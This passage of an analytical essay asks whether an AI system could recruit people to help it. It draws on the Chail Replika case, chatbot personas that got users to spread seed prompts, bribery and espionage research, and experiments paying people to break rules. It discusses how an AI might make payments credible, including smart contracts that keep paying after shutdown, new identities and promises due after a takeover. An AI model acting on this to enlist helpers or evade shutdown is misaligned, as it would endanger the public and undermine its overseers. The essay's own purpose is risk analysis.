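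AI systems may be better placed to offer attention than money, because many people already confide in them. *The Guru in Your Pocket* (Shipley, 2026) cites Pew Research Center figures that about one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, use chatbots for emotional support or advice. A chatbot can give each of them as much attention as they want, but this helps an AI system recruit people only if it gets them to do something they wouldn't otherwise have done.

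#### The case of Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He wore a metal mask, held a loaded crossbow and told an officer he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month talking to Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. Singleton, Gerken and McMahon (2023) reported for BBC News that he and Sarai had exchanged more than 5,000 messages.

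Krook recounts that when Chail told Sarai he was an assassin, the chatbot answered "I'm impressed", and when he said his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it answered "That's very wise". Three days before the attack, he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and Sarai told him that would be all right.

However, *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) shows that Chail formed his plan and chose his weapon before he joined Replika on 2 December 2021, so the chatbot had no part in either. He thought of killing the Queen early in 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre. He applied for military and police jobs that might bring him closer to her, and he bought the crossbow on 9 November.

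The chatbot, Sarai, may still have strengthened Chail's resolve. One psychiatrist thought that Chail, who was lonely, depressed and suicidal, would have been particularly vulnerable to its encouragement. Another, instructed by the prosecution, thought its supportive replies might have reinforced his intentions. Chail himself said that being united with Sarai after death was quite a big motivation. Krook writes that the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but the sentencing remarks present that view as psychiatric evidence. The judge concluded that Chail had become psychotic by the time of the attack and held a delusional belief that he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot.

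Sarai also gave Chail a reason not to carry out the plan. On 11 December, after he said that he would probably die, the chatbot told him that his purpose was to live. He later told police that he had remembered those words while hiding in the castle grounds and had come out because of them. The judge accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan.

This was not recruitment, because nothing in the remarks suggests that Sarai asked Chail to attack anyone or needed it done. The chatbot gave him approval and affection, which he badly wanted, and mostly agreed with what he said, both when he wished to kill and, at moments, when he considered living. The case does suggest that a chatbot can strongly influence someone attached to it, even in the middle of a crime. A system with a purpose of its own could try to use that influence. But Chail was seriously ill and already committed to his plan,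 so his case is poor evidence that affection could lead an ordinary person to start one.

Chail also had doubts about the reward. He once told Sarai that it loved him because of its programming, and asked how much of that was a lie. Because a chatbot can easily praise everyone, its praise may mean less to anyone who thinks about this.

#### Users who spread a chatbot's messages

In a stranger set of cases, which began in 2025, the chatbots did ask for something. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), the researcher Adele Lopez described users who believed they had "awakened" a persona in a chatbot, usually OpenAI's ChatGPT 4o. She looked through hundreds of accounts, mostly on Reddit. Many users introduced their persona in long posts that the AI had largely written. Some then took on a project, such as building a website, campaigning for AI rights, or spreading "seeds", prompts meant to produce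 similar personas in other people's chatbots. The personas often wrote about a mystical "Spiral", so Lopez called the belief system spiralism.

*Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports a count of about 10,000 cases in 2025. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that the personas began directing a project in about 30% of cases, and quotes a Reddit user's joke: "We are being used as copy and paste bots". Nobody paid these people, but they got a relationship, a community and a mission, and sometimes a title such as "Flamebearer".

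This comes closer to recruitment than anything in the Chail case, because there was both a request and a reward. It is less clear that the reward was given in exchange for doing what was asked. A persona may call its user a Flamebearer whether or not the user posts a manifesto, and some users would have campaigned for AI rights anyway.

The bigger problem is deception. The recruitment label fits only if people would still help after learning the truth, and many of these users apparently helped because they believed a conscious being had awakened and needed them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and found that the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21% of their messages. Users who would have stopped on learning that this was false were socially engineered,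 even though nobody may have planned the deception. Someone who knew the persona was a product of the software, but kept posting because they enjoyed the community, was closer to a recruit. The posts alone aren't enough to tell these two kinds of user apart.

It is also unclear who, if anyone, was doing the recruiting. Lopez compares the personas to parasites, which can exploit a host without intending to. Prompts that move people to copy them will spread whether or not any system intends it. The cases therefore don't show that an AI system enlisted people to further a goal of its own.

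They do show that some people will work hard for a chatbot without pay. But the work was mostly writing and posting, which users could do from home at little risk, and it didn't achieve much. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that many of the accounts drew little or no engagement. Lopez found that the phenomenon was more common among people with a mental illness, heavy drug use or an interest in mysticism. Attachment may lead a few people to put in a lot of effort, but the recruiter can't choose who becomes attached, and those who do may not include anyone with access to a laboratory.

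### Protection, and the line between offers and threats

A recruiter can also promise to keep someone safe. This reward is the hardest to classify because "help me and you will be safe" can be a kindness or a threat.

In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished offers from threats by comparing a proposal with what would have happened without it. Accepting an offer makes a person better off and refusing it leaves them no worse off, whereas refusing a threat makes them worse off. A clerk who turns down a $5,000 bribe is no worse off than before, so the bribe is an offer. A clerk who defies a blackmailer loses privacy that was not at risk before the blackmailer appeared, so the blackmail is a threat. Some proposals are both, as when a recruiter offers $5,000 for a document and threatens a beating for refusing.

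The difficulty is deciding what would otherwise have happened. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because the owner has no right to beat anyone. Nozick resolved this by comparing the proposal with whichever course of events the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer never to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

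The same reasoning applies to promises an AI system might make, such as Karnofsky's example of better treatment for helpers once AIs are in charge. This promise is an offer if the system would treat everyone decently and its helpers especially well. It is a threat if everyone who refused could expect to starve, even if the system had planned to starve them before it made the proposal. People would prefer that the system didn't seize power and starve anyone, so under Nozick's rule the proposal should be compared with that outcome. A promise of safety is therefore pressure rather than a reward when the system itself creates the danger, but it can be a real offer when the danger comes from somebody else, such as a violent gang or a rival AI.

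A promised reward that depends on an AI system taking power is also worth less the less likely that outcome seems. Suppose a clerk would value good treatment under an AI government at $500,000 but gives the system a 2% chance of taking power. The promise is then worth at most $10,000 to the clerk, before accounting for the risk that the system breaks its word or that the clerk goes to prison. At a 50% chance, it would be worth up to $250,000. Such promises are therefore weakest early on, when a system has little power and most needs help, and become persuasive only once the system already looks likely to win.

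Shelter from prosecution can matter sooner, but mostly to people who have already broken the law. Eight of the spies in Herbig's data escaped trial by defecting to the country they had served. An AI system has no territory and no power to pardon, so it would need a government as a partner to offer this kind of protection. A political leader who used AI to seize power could offer both refuge and pardons. Even states can't always provide protection in time. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel, spied for the CIA and MI6 after they promised to take care of him if he chose to settle in the West, but he never got there.

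Protection from discovery can be a powerful reward on a smaller scale. When Ames first walked into the Soviet embassy in 1985, he meant to sell some information once, for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB officer who dealt with him, recalled telling Ames that the KGB's only concern was his safety, and asking how it could protect him without knowing who might inform on him. Ames wrote out a list of nearly every CIA source in the Soviet Union. Cherkashin may flatter himself in his memoir, but by his account the offer of protection got far more from Ames than the money had. It worked only because Ames had already committed a crime. By Nozick's test it was still an offer, since Ames had put himself in danger and Cherkashin didn't threaten to expose him.

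Some recruiters create the danger deliberately. Røseth described cases in Ukraine in which handlers lured people into tasks that seemed unconnected to Russian intelligence, then blackmailed them with information about those tasks. Burkett writes that people coerced into spying are often angry and resentful, and do just enough to avoid punishment. Coercion was a motive for only 11 of the 209 spies Herbig studied. Someone who refuses to cooperate under threat is still in danger, so they have a stronger reason to go to the police than someone who declines a bribe, unless they are more afraid of what the police would learn.

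### People who need no reward

Some people would help because they believe in the cause. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years without a salary. Kim Philby, a senior officer in Britain's MI6, spied for the Soviet Union without pay from 1933 until he defected. In Herbig's data, 24 people received nothing because they acted from ideology or loyalty to another country and didn't ask for money. Burkett reports that counterintelligence officers consider such people a much greater threat than those who spy for cash. Unpaid spies have no unexplained income, and a rival can't win them over by offering more money.

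Some people think AI systems deserve rights or freedom, and a few of them might break the law to help a system they believed its owners were mistreating. This wouldn't be recruitment, because the helpers would get nothing in exchange, but the system could get the same help from them as from people it recruited. Most people who hold such views won't break the law for an AI system, and campaigning for AI rights is legal. Lopez is alarmed by much of what the personas wrote, but says she is most comfortable with their advocacy for AI rights, because it is mostly honest and matches what many of the users already value.

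To recruit this kind of helper, a system has to find people whose beliefs already incline them to help it, or change what people believe, because a better offer won't create one. This is slower and less reliable than paying people. If the system lies about its aims, its helpers may turn on it when they find out. Someone who risked prison to free a mind they thought was mistreated would care a great deal about the lie, while someone who took $5,000 may not. The person who risked prison would also know enough to be a very useful witness.

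## Why a person would trust an offer from an AI system

A reward persuades only someone who expects to receive it. Most employees don't worry much about this, because they can go to court if their wages never arrive. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling described a corporation's legal "right" to be sued as "the power to make a promise." Without that right, a company couldn't borrow money or sign contracts, because its partners would have no protection.

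*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that under today's law, contracts between people and AIs as capable as humans would be "unenforceable at best." The system would be its developer's property, and a developer who found it even partly misaligned would have a strong incentive to turn it off or reprogram it. Salib and Goldstein want to give such systems the right to make contracts so that people and AIs can trade. That right wouldn't help an AI recruit people for a crime, because courts don't enforce agreements to commit crimes.

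An AI system that offers to pay a clerk for a document needs a credible promise, one the clerk has good reason to expect it to keep. Once the clerk has sent the document, the system has what it wanted and may have no reason to pay. Neither an AI system nor a human briber can offer an enforceable contract, but a person bribed by a human often knows who the briber is and that the briber also fears exposure. A clerk who gets an email from an AI system may not know who sent it or whether the sender fears exposure.

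### A rule for accepting an offer

Suppose a person is motivated by gain but has some reluctance to do wrong. That person accepts an offer when

*tR* − *dL* − *m* > 0

Here *R* is the reward and *t* is the chance that the recruiter pays it. The chance that the authorities find out is *d*, and *L* is the helper's loss if they do, including any fine, lost job or time in prison. The moral cost, *m*, is the smallest sum that would compensate the helper for doing something they think is wrong.

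Suppose a clerk could earn $5,000 for providing a document, with a 5% chance of losing $40,000 and a moral cost of $1,500. (These numbers are invented.) The expected loss is $2,000, so helping costs the clerk $3,500 in total. If the clerk sees a 60% chance of being paid, the reward is worth $3,000, which is $500 less than the cost, so the clerk refuses. At 90%, the reward is worth $4,500, which is $1,000 more than the cost, so the clerk accepts. The clerk's answer changes from no to yes at 70%.

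A recruiter can make up for low trust with a bigger reward, but only to a point. At 60% trust, a reward above about $5,833 would be enough. At 10% trust, the reward would have to exceed $35,000, which might look suspicious.

The rule treats payment and punishment as separate risks, which is wrong if the offer might be a police trap. Suppose the clerk sees a 10% chance of a trap, which would mean no payment and certain punishment, and that the earlier favourable figures apply otherwise. The chance of payment falls only from 90% to 81%, but the chance of punishment rises from 5% to 14.5%. The sum drops from +$1,000 to −$3,250. For an insider with a lot to lose, a small suspicion of a trap can matter much more than doubts about payment.

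### Do AI agents keep their promises?

Experiments give some idea of what *t* should be, though none involved recruiting anyone for a crime. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six simple games. In one, players can put tokens into a common pot, which the game multiplies and shares out, and each player does best by giving nothing while the others give. The researchers assigned each model a public announcement of what it would do, then let it choose privately. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios.

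This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the models hadn't made the promises themselves and each game lasted a single round, with no penalty for breaking a promise. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) came closer to real dealings by having agents negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several simulated weeks. The agents breached their contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of episodes. When the researchers instructed them not to, or gave them institutional incentives to comply, the range fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, although the agents also earned significantly less. An agent can therefore be a fairly reliable partner if whoever sets it up wants it to be, but this offers a helper little reassurance, because the helper usually can't see the agent's instructions.

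Agents can also break promises for reasons other than self-interest. *Empty Commitments* (2026) describes agents that promise things they have no means of doing. An agent without a payment account might still promise $5,000. It might also promise to keep a conversation secret while its developer stores every word, which should worry a helper more, because stored conversations raise the chance of getting caught. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that in simulated workplace chats, larger models dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to, even someone other than the person they had promised. If a hiring agent behaved the same way, a stranger's message could cancel a helper's pay.

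People may not consider any of this. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) notes that trust in AI mostly concerns a system's ability and reliability, rather than its honesty or intentions. That suits a navigation app, but a helper needs to know whether the system will pay when it no longer has to. In the group experiment in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), participants gave similar ratings for trust and fairness whether their teammate was labelled an AI or a human. The label alone may therefore not put people off, at least in an anonymous game with no risk of prison.

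### Advances, instalments and escrow

Paying in advance would reassure the clerk, but a clerk who already has the whole $5,000 can keep it and do nothing. A partial advance has the same weakness. Suppose the recruiter pays $2,000 now and promises $3,000 later, which the clerk thinks is 60% likely to arrive. The promise is then worth $1,800 to the clerk, and doing the job costs $3,500, so the deal is worth $2,000 + $1,800 − $3,500, or +$300, and the clerk accepts. But once the clerk has the $2,000, doing the job would bring in an expected $1,800 at a cost of $3,500, so a clerk who cares only about gain would keep the advance and not do the job.

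An advance therefore has to make the clerk more confident of receiving the rest of the money. If a $1,000 advance raised the chance of receiving the other $4,000 to 90%, finishing the job would be worth $3,600, just above what it costs.

Human criminals have tried to recruit people with rewards. Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, describes in *'You'll never need to work again'* how a stranger called Syndicate offered him 15% of any ransom in return for access to his computer. NDTV's *Cyber Criminals Offer Reporter Life Changing Money To Hack BBC* reports that the stranger claimed to belong to Medusa, a ransomware group, which extorts money by locking or stealing organisations' data. The stranger later offered 25% of a ransom that might reach tens of millions, plus a deposit of half a bitcoin, about $55,000, as a "trust payment". The stranger apparently thought that a promised share of millions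 wouldn't be convincing without some money up front. People would have much the same doubt about an offer from an anonymous AI system.

Instalments limit how much either side can lose. Schelling observed that a threat is more believable when the person making it can split it into smaller ones, because carrying out the first few shows that the rest are serious. He suggested that frequent loan repayments might follow a similar principle. The same logic applies to rewards. A clerk who sells ten documents for $500 each, and waits for the money each time, never has more than one document unpaid. James Fondren similarly sold his opinion papers one at a time.

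Many jobs, such as a guard opening a door, can't easily be split into instalments. Instalments can also fail if both sides know which payment is the last. The recruiter has no further reason to make that payment, so the helper has no reason to do the last piece of work. Once both sides expect the last exchange to fail, the same reasoning applies to the one before it, and so on. Open-ended arrangements are less prone to this problem because neither side knows which exchange will be the last.

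Escrow deals with both fears, because the recruiter can't take the money back once a third party holds it, and the helper can't collect it without doing the work. SC Media's *Attempted insider attack against BBC detailed* refers to the deposit offered to Tidy as escrow. RentAHuman also holds payments in escrow.

Both sides still have to trust whoever holds the money. A lawful escrow service would probably refuse to handle an obvious bribe, and an unlawful one might steal the money. Lawful escrow is therefore most useful to a recruiter when the task looks innocent, which favours hiring unwitting helpers over bribing insiders.

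### Reputation

*Credible Commitments* (Slantchev, 2014) describes ways to make a promise believable, including reducing one's own freedom of action and changing one's future payoffs. Escrow reduces the recruiter's freedom to withhold the reward. A reputation changes the recruiter's future payoffs, because a recruiter that cheats one helper may struggle to find others.

How well this works depends on how long the recruiter expects to keep hiring. Suppose each job is worth $2,000 to the recruiter after it has paid the helper, and one broken promise would end all future hiring. If there is always a 90% chance of another job, the recruiter can expect nine more on average, worth $18,000, so it would lose money overall by cheating a helper out of $5,000. If the chance is only 50%, it can expect one more job, worth $2,000, and it would gain by cheating. An AI system whose developer might replace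 it next month could easily be in the second position.

The calculation also assumes that future helpers hear about the broken promise. Schelling pointed out that a bargain may be impossible if there is no "audience" to which someone can pledge a reputation. A shop's customers can post reviews, but a clerk who never received a promised bribe can't complain in public without confessing. An AI agent might also be able to escape a bad reputation by opening a new account under a new name.

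NDTV reports that the stranger who approached Tidy tried to build trust by sending him a link to Medusa's website. A new AI system has no track record like Medusa's to point to. It could pretend to be an established gang, but that would make the offer partly social engineering.

### Paying through a smart contract

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain and no single one controls. The program can hold cryptocurrency and pay it out automatically once a condition is met. In most cases, even its creator can't change it afterwards. In 2016, Ari Juels, Ahmed Kosba and Elaine Shi argued that criminals could use such programs, which they called "criminal smart contracts", to pay for crimes. The program would offer a reward for a crime and pay whoever could prove they had committed it. As Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) describe the idea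 in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, criminals who don't trust each other could then do business without needing "honor among thieves".

Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that automatic payment could help an AI agent attract people who would otherwise distrust it and who know that no court would help them. It would also address the worry about shutdown, because the smart contract could keep attracting people long after someone had switched off the agent that wrote it.

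The hard part is checking that the crime took place. A smart contract can use only the data on its ledger unless a service called an oracle supplies outside information. An oracle can easily supply a price or a temperature, but deciding whether someone committed a particular crime, and whether the person claiming the money did it, takes judgement. Allen and colleagues think that having a language model read news reports is one of the most promising ways to automate that judgement, so better AI makes the scheme more practical. If the model wrongly rejects a claim, the helper has taken all the risk without being paid and has nobody to appeal to.

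The oracle also offers a way to stop the scheme. Allen and colleagues suggest that a model could refuse to answer when the contract behind a question looks criminal. They admit that this safeguard would sometimes block harmless requests and miss harmful ones, and that somebody could set up a rival oracle without it.

The money is also less safe than it looks. Investigators can trace many payments on a public ledger. Some issuers of stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money) can freeze them, and exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into cash often have to check their customers' identities. Marino and Juels accept that limits like these would reduce the harms they describe. Both papers describe what could happen, and Allen and colleagues list criminal contracts as a future risk.

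Even a perfect smart contract would only guarantee payment. The person could still have moral objections, and the offer could still be a trap, because the police can fund a contract as easily as anyone else. Even if payment were certain, the clerk who saw a 10% chance of a trap would still be $2,300 short of accepting.

### Promises that fall due after a takeover

None of these devices works well for the promise Karnofsky described in Cold Takes, in which AIs offer their helpers better treatment once the AIs are in charge. The reward doesn't exist yet, so nobody can hold it in escrow. Salib and Goldstein similarly point out that if people and AIs agreed not to destroy each other and one side broke the agreement, no one would be left to sue.

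A system that had taken power might still keep its word, since doing so would cost it very little. Suppose it controlled an economy worth $100 trillion a year and owed 1,000 helpers $500,000 each. It would owe $500 million in total, or 0.0005% of one year's output. Even a very slight preference for keeping promises would be enough for it to pay. Shulman made the same cost argument to Patel, but he also said that an AI's promises of good treatment "might even be true, they might not", and that people would have difficulty telling.

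However, the low cost of keeping a promise is a weak reason to trust it, because a system with no preference at all for keeping promises would break it to save the money. Such a system would also have made the same promise, so the helper cannot tell from the promise which kind of system is making it.

The system might also keep its promises so that others would believe it. If some countries were still independent, or other AI systems still had power, betraying the early helpers would warn everyone else. Sajja and Zimmermann mention a related idea from decision theory, resolute choice, which holds that committing to keep an agreement can be rational because nobody would sign it otherwise. But that only works if the other side can tell a real commitment from a fake one.

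The economists Robin Hanson and James Miller have discussed a version of this problem within coalitions. A group might agree to kill everyone over 80 and share out their property. Its members may promise each other to do this only once, but they have no good reason to believe it, since some survivors could form a new coalition against others. French revolutionaries turned on each other in this way. Fear of being next could lead even ruthless AI systems to respect property and keep their agreements.

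Miller suggested that AI systems could escape that fear if they could read and rewrite each other's code, because they could then make sure that no member would ever want to betray the rest. People can't rewrite themselves this way and may not be able to read the code. The AIs could then trust each other in a way that excluded their human helpers, and they would have less need for a reputation for treating helpers well.

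The main reason to doubt the offer is that the helper would have no leverage after a takeover. A clerk waiting for $5,000 can threaten to go to the police, but after a takeover the police might work for the AI system. The Aztecs' enemies had armies when they joined the Spaniards, and the Spaniards subjugated them anyway.

Under the acceptance rule, these doubts quickly reduce the value of a promise. For a promise of this kind, *t* is the chance that the system takes power multiplied by the chance that it then keeps its word. Suppose, as before, that the clerk values good treatment under an AI government at $500,000 and gives the system a 2% chance of taking power. If the clerk also thinks it is 30% likely to keep its word, the promise is worth $3,000. That is less than the $3,500 cost of helping, even though the promised reward is 100 times the original bribe.

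### Trusting the helper

The recruiter has to trust the helper too. A helper can take an advance and disappear, send a worthless document or report the offer. Tidy consulted his BBC editors, posed as a potential insider to learn more, and then published the story. The recruiter had offered $55,000 to win his trust but had no good way to check whether he was trustworthy.

Schelling described the same problem using the example of a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding. One desperate solution is for the prisoner to commit a crime in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose it if the prisoner talked.

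Doing the job can itself deter a person from reporting the recruiter. A clerk who has sold a document can't report the buyer without admitting to the sale. The recruiter is therefore most exposed just after making an offer, when the clerk knows what it wants but has done nothing wrong. Someone who helped unwittingly, for example by taking photographs in good faith, has little to hide and remains free to talk even after the job.

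Reporting also competes with the recruiter's offer. At a 90% chance of payment, the clerk comes out $1,000 ahead by helping, so a reward of more than $1,000 for reporting would make reporting the better deal. The recruiter could raise its offer, but it wouldn't know what the clerk could get elsewhere.

Computer scientists have studied a small version of this contest. Suppose a customer pays two companies to run the same calculation and compares their answers to catch cheating. The companies could agree to give the same wrong answer. *Earn While You Reveal* (2023) describes a "Prisoner's Contract" that puts them in a prisoner's dilemma, so neither can rely on the other to stick to the plot. A ringleader can get around this with a "Colluder's Contract", a smart contract that makes its bribe to the other company enforceable. The customer can respond with a "Traitor's Contract", a smart contract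 that makes the customer's counter-offer credible to a company willing to betray the plot.

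## How people respond when paid to break rules

The earlier examples used made-up numbers for how many people would accept an offer and what they would lose by helping. There is some real evidence, but it comes from two kinds of sources that are hard to combine. Researchers have paid people to ignore rules or safety advice and recorded how everyone responded, but the sums and misdeeds were small. Court files and company statements describe offers of up to a million dollars, but they cover only the offers that somebody discovered.

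### Running an unknown program for a dollar

In *It's All About The Benjamins* (2011), Christin, Egelman and colleagues tested whether people would ignore basic security advice and run a program from an unknown source if someone paid them to. They used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs, often for a few cents. Their task offered workers the chance to "get paid to do nothing". Workers who accepted it learned they had to download a program, run it for an hour and submit the code it displayed at the end. The researchers didn't tell them what the program did.

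The program was harmless: it ran a countdown and sent back information about the computer, including a list of the other programs running on it. But the workers had no way of knowing it was harmless. The researchers posted the task from a personal account and hosted the program on a private web domain with no visible link to their university. They reposted the task every week for five weeks, raising the payment from $0.01 to $1.00, and paid nobody twice.

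| Payment | Viewed the task | Downloaded the program | Ran it | Share of viewers who ran it | Share of downloaders who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 291 | 141 | 64 | 22% | 45% |
| $0.05 | 272 | 135 | 60 | 22% | 44% |
| $0.10 | 363 | 190 | 73 | 20% | 38% |
| $0.50 | 823 | 510 | 294 | 36% | 58% |
| $1.00 | 1,105 | 738 | 474 | 43% | 64% |

The figures of 58% at 50 cents and 64% at a dollar are shares of the people who had already downloaded the program, though a news report on the security site Vulners presents them as shares of the people who viewed the task. The shares of viewers, 36% and 43%, are more useful for judging how many people would accept an offer, but they are probably still too high because they leave out everyone who saw "get paid to do nothing" in a list of jobs and scrolled past.

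Raising the payment from one cent to a dollar only about doubled the share of viewers who ran the program. It had a bigger effect on how many people viewed the task, since many workers ignore tasks that pay less than 50 cents. In total, the program ran on 474 computers at a dollar, compared with 64 at a cent. Those 64 cost roughly 64 cents altogether. Criminals at the time were advertising access to hijacked computers for as little as three or four cents each, so paying the owners directly could be cheaper, though only for a small number of machines.

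Workers also did the job more reliably when they were paid more. At one cent, 46.5% of the codes they submitted were invalid, which the researchers treated as attempts to cheat, compared with 14.8% at a dollar. The share who kept the program running for the full hour rose from 59% to 82%. A recruiter who pays very little may therefore get many helpers who don't do the job, and most harmful jobs don't produce a code that makes cheating easy to spot.

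Other things besides price changed from week to week. Workers discussed the task on forums and ranked it as legitimate, because it paid on time and their antivirus software didn't flag it. This reputation may explain some of the increase in later weeks. But people couldn't take part twice, so some of the most willing were missing from the later, better-paid rounds, which would make the effect of price look smaller than it was.

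#### Who took the money

Few of the workers took precautions. At least 17 of the 965 who ran the program used a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can shield the real one, but some of those may just have been Mac or Linux users who needed Windows for the task. For half of the downloads, the program asked for administrator access, which made newer versions of Windows display a warning, but the warning had no detectable effect.

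Up to 79% of the workers had security software running, but at least 16% already had malware. Malware was somewhat more common among workers with security software (17.6%) than among those without it (11.6%). The researchers suggested that people who trust their security software may take more risks.

Higher payments attracted more cautious people, who in the researchers' words "should have known better". In an exit survey of 513 participants, those paid 50 cents or a dollar rated programs from Mechanical Turk as more dangerous than those paid ten cents or less did (2.92 compared with 2.43 on a five-point scale). They were also more likely to have an up-to-date version of Windows. This pattern fits the acceptance rule, in which a bigger reward persuades people with more reasons to refuse.

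Christin and colleagues concluded that users are "generally unopposed" to running unknown programs as long as the payment exceeds the inconvenience. They added that about 70% of those surveyed understood the danger but ran the program anyway. However, the survey covered only people who had finished the task, so it left out anyone who refused. At every price, most people who viewed the task did not run the program. Some presumably thought it was unsafe, while others may not have wanted to leave a computer running for an hour.

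In *Paying People to Infect their Computers* (2014), the security writer Bruce Schneier pointed out another gap, which is that nobody knows who these workers were or whether they were using their own computers. This matters because someone in an internet café has much less to lose from a virus.

#### What carries over to a bribe

Workers had very little reason to refuse this offer. Running a strange program is legal, so they had no punishment to fear. Mechanical Turk handled the payment, so they could reasonably expect their dollar. They had also clicked through a consent form saying that this was research, which probably reassured them, though a criminal could have faked it. They only had to give up an hour of computer time and accept some risk of infection. A clerk who considers selling a confidential contract faces a possible prison sentence and knows that the sale is wrong. We can learn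 almost nothing from the experiment about how much money would outweigh those deterrents.

The study is more useful as evidence about unwitting helpers, because hundreds of people ran a program for an anonymous client without learning what it was for. If the program had been malicious, it could have used their computers to attack others, and most of the harm from those attacks would have fallen on strangers. A recruiter whose task looks legal and easy may meet little resistance.

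The closest thing to a replication is *Putting Out a HIT*, by Kanich, Checkoway and Mowery, also from 2011. The researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers a few cents to say which antivirus software they used, then offered a random bonus of 1 to 15 cents for downloading and running a short script. Of the workers who completed the survey, 38% ran the script. Among workers in India, the only group large enough for the comparison, those offered bigger bonuses were more likely to run it. The offer was more honest than the one in the first experiment, because the researchers explained what the script did and invited workers to read it. The similar result is some evidence that the first wasn't a fluke, but both studies are about 15 years old and used the same website.

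Companies and individuals do buy this kind of help. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) counted 361 campaigns that paid people to install smartphone apps, usually to test or rate them. The campaigns covered 16,934 tasks worth $8,375, or about 49 cents each. One campaign asked workers to install an app, open it for 30 seconds and write a review, and 370 took part. It could have been an honest test of the app on many different phones, but workers had no easy way to check whether it was.

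### Passwords for chocolate

An employee's password would be more useful to an outsider trying to get into a company than a random person's computer. *Trick with treat* (Happ, Melzer and Steffgen, 2016) tested whether a small gift would make people reveal their passwords. Student interviewers gave 1,208 people a two-minute survey on computer security that included the question "what is your current password?" Everyone received chocolate, either at the beginning, just before the password question or at the end.

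Melzer, one of the researchers, later presented the detailed results in *Social Engineering by Chocolate* (2017). Of the people who got the chocolate at the end, 29.8% revealed their password, compared with 39.9% of those who got it at the beginning and 47.9% of those who got it just before the question. The researchers attribute the difference to reciprocity, which seems to be strongest right after a favour.

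These percentages cover only the 724 people who said afterwards that they had told the truth. If we count passwords only from those people but divide by everyone in each group, the figures fall to about 18% with chocolate at the end, 25% with chocolate at the beginning and 27% with chocolate just before the question. The gift still seems to help, but most of the advantage of giving it just before the question rather than at the beginning disappears.

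Nobody checked whether the passwords worked. People could have invented one and then claimed to be truthful, or given the password to an account they didn't care about. The group that had not yet received any chocolate also gave up many passwords, so friendliness and a plausible survey accounted for much of the disclosure.

The study also didn't quite test recruitment, because the interviewers gave the chocolate as a thank-you and never offered to trade it for a password. Many participants would presumably have refused if they had thought the interviewer might use the answer. The study is better evidence that a gift can lower someone's guard than that people will knowingly sell access.

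Small gifts don't always work. In *When the context backfires*, Arráiz, Bhanot and Calero (2020) had bank officers in Ecuador invite 793 small-business owners to a training programme, and gave a random group a premium chocolate with the invitation. The chocolate reduced participation by 8.3 percentage points, though the researchers had expected it to increase participation. Joining a training course isn't breaking a rule, but the result suggests that a recruiter's gift may not win goodwill.

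### When an AI advises people to lie

In those experiments, people made and delivered the offers. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) tested whether people would follow dishonest advice written by an AI. Each of the 1,817 participants rolled a die in private and reported the result. They stood to earn 50p for each point they reported, up to £3 for a six, although only a tenth of them would receive this money. The researchers couldn't see the rolls, but they knew that honest reports would average about 3.5.

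Participants who got no advice reported an average of 3.98, so some of them were already lying. Those who read AI-written advice encouraging them to lie reported an average of 4.59. Human-written advice had nearly the same effect (4.58), and telling participants that an AI had written the advice made no difference (4.61). AI-written advice to be honest didn't reduce lying (4.00).

The size of the effect is easier to see in the share of participants who reported a six, the most profitable number. If everyone were honest, about 17% would report a six. Without advice, 21% did, and the AI's dishonest advice raised the share to 32%, though most people still reported another number.

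The AI only gave advice, and the reward for lying was the same with or without it, so the advice must have worked by making people more comfortable taking the reward. Participants who read advice to lie and knew its source found lying more justifiable than did those who read advice to be honest. In the acceptance rule, this kind of persuasion lowers the moral cost of helping, so a recruiter who combined a payment with a good excuse might be able to pay less.

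The model was GPT-J, which is small and old by today's standards. The researchers fine-tuned it on advice from people and selected coherent texts, which participants could read but not discuss. A current model could hold a conversation and answer each person's objections, which would probably make it more persuasive. But the lie was also very easy to tell. Nobody could catch the liars, nobody was obviously harmed, and the most anyone could gain was £2.50. The result is therefore weak evidence that an AI could persuade an accountant to commit fraud.

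### People who follow instructions to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to recruitment, because some participants had to decide whether to cheat for money on someone else's behalf. The researchers first asked 390 people to write instructions for reporting ten die rolls on their behalf. The writers would earn more if the reported numbers were higher, and some asked for as many sixes as possible. Another 975 people then received the instructions and made the reports.

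These helpers could earn a bonus of five cents for every report that matched what the writer wanted, up to 50 cents. Only two of the ten rolls were sixes, so a helper who refused an instruction to report all sixes would give up 40 cents if that instruction was the one that counted for the bonus.

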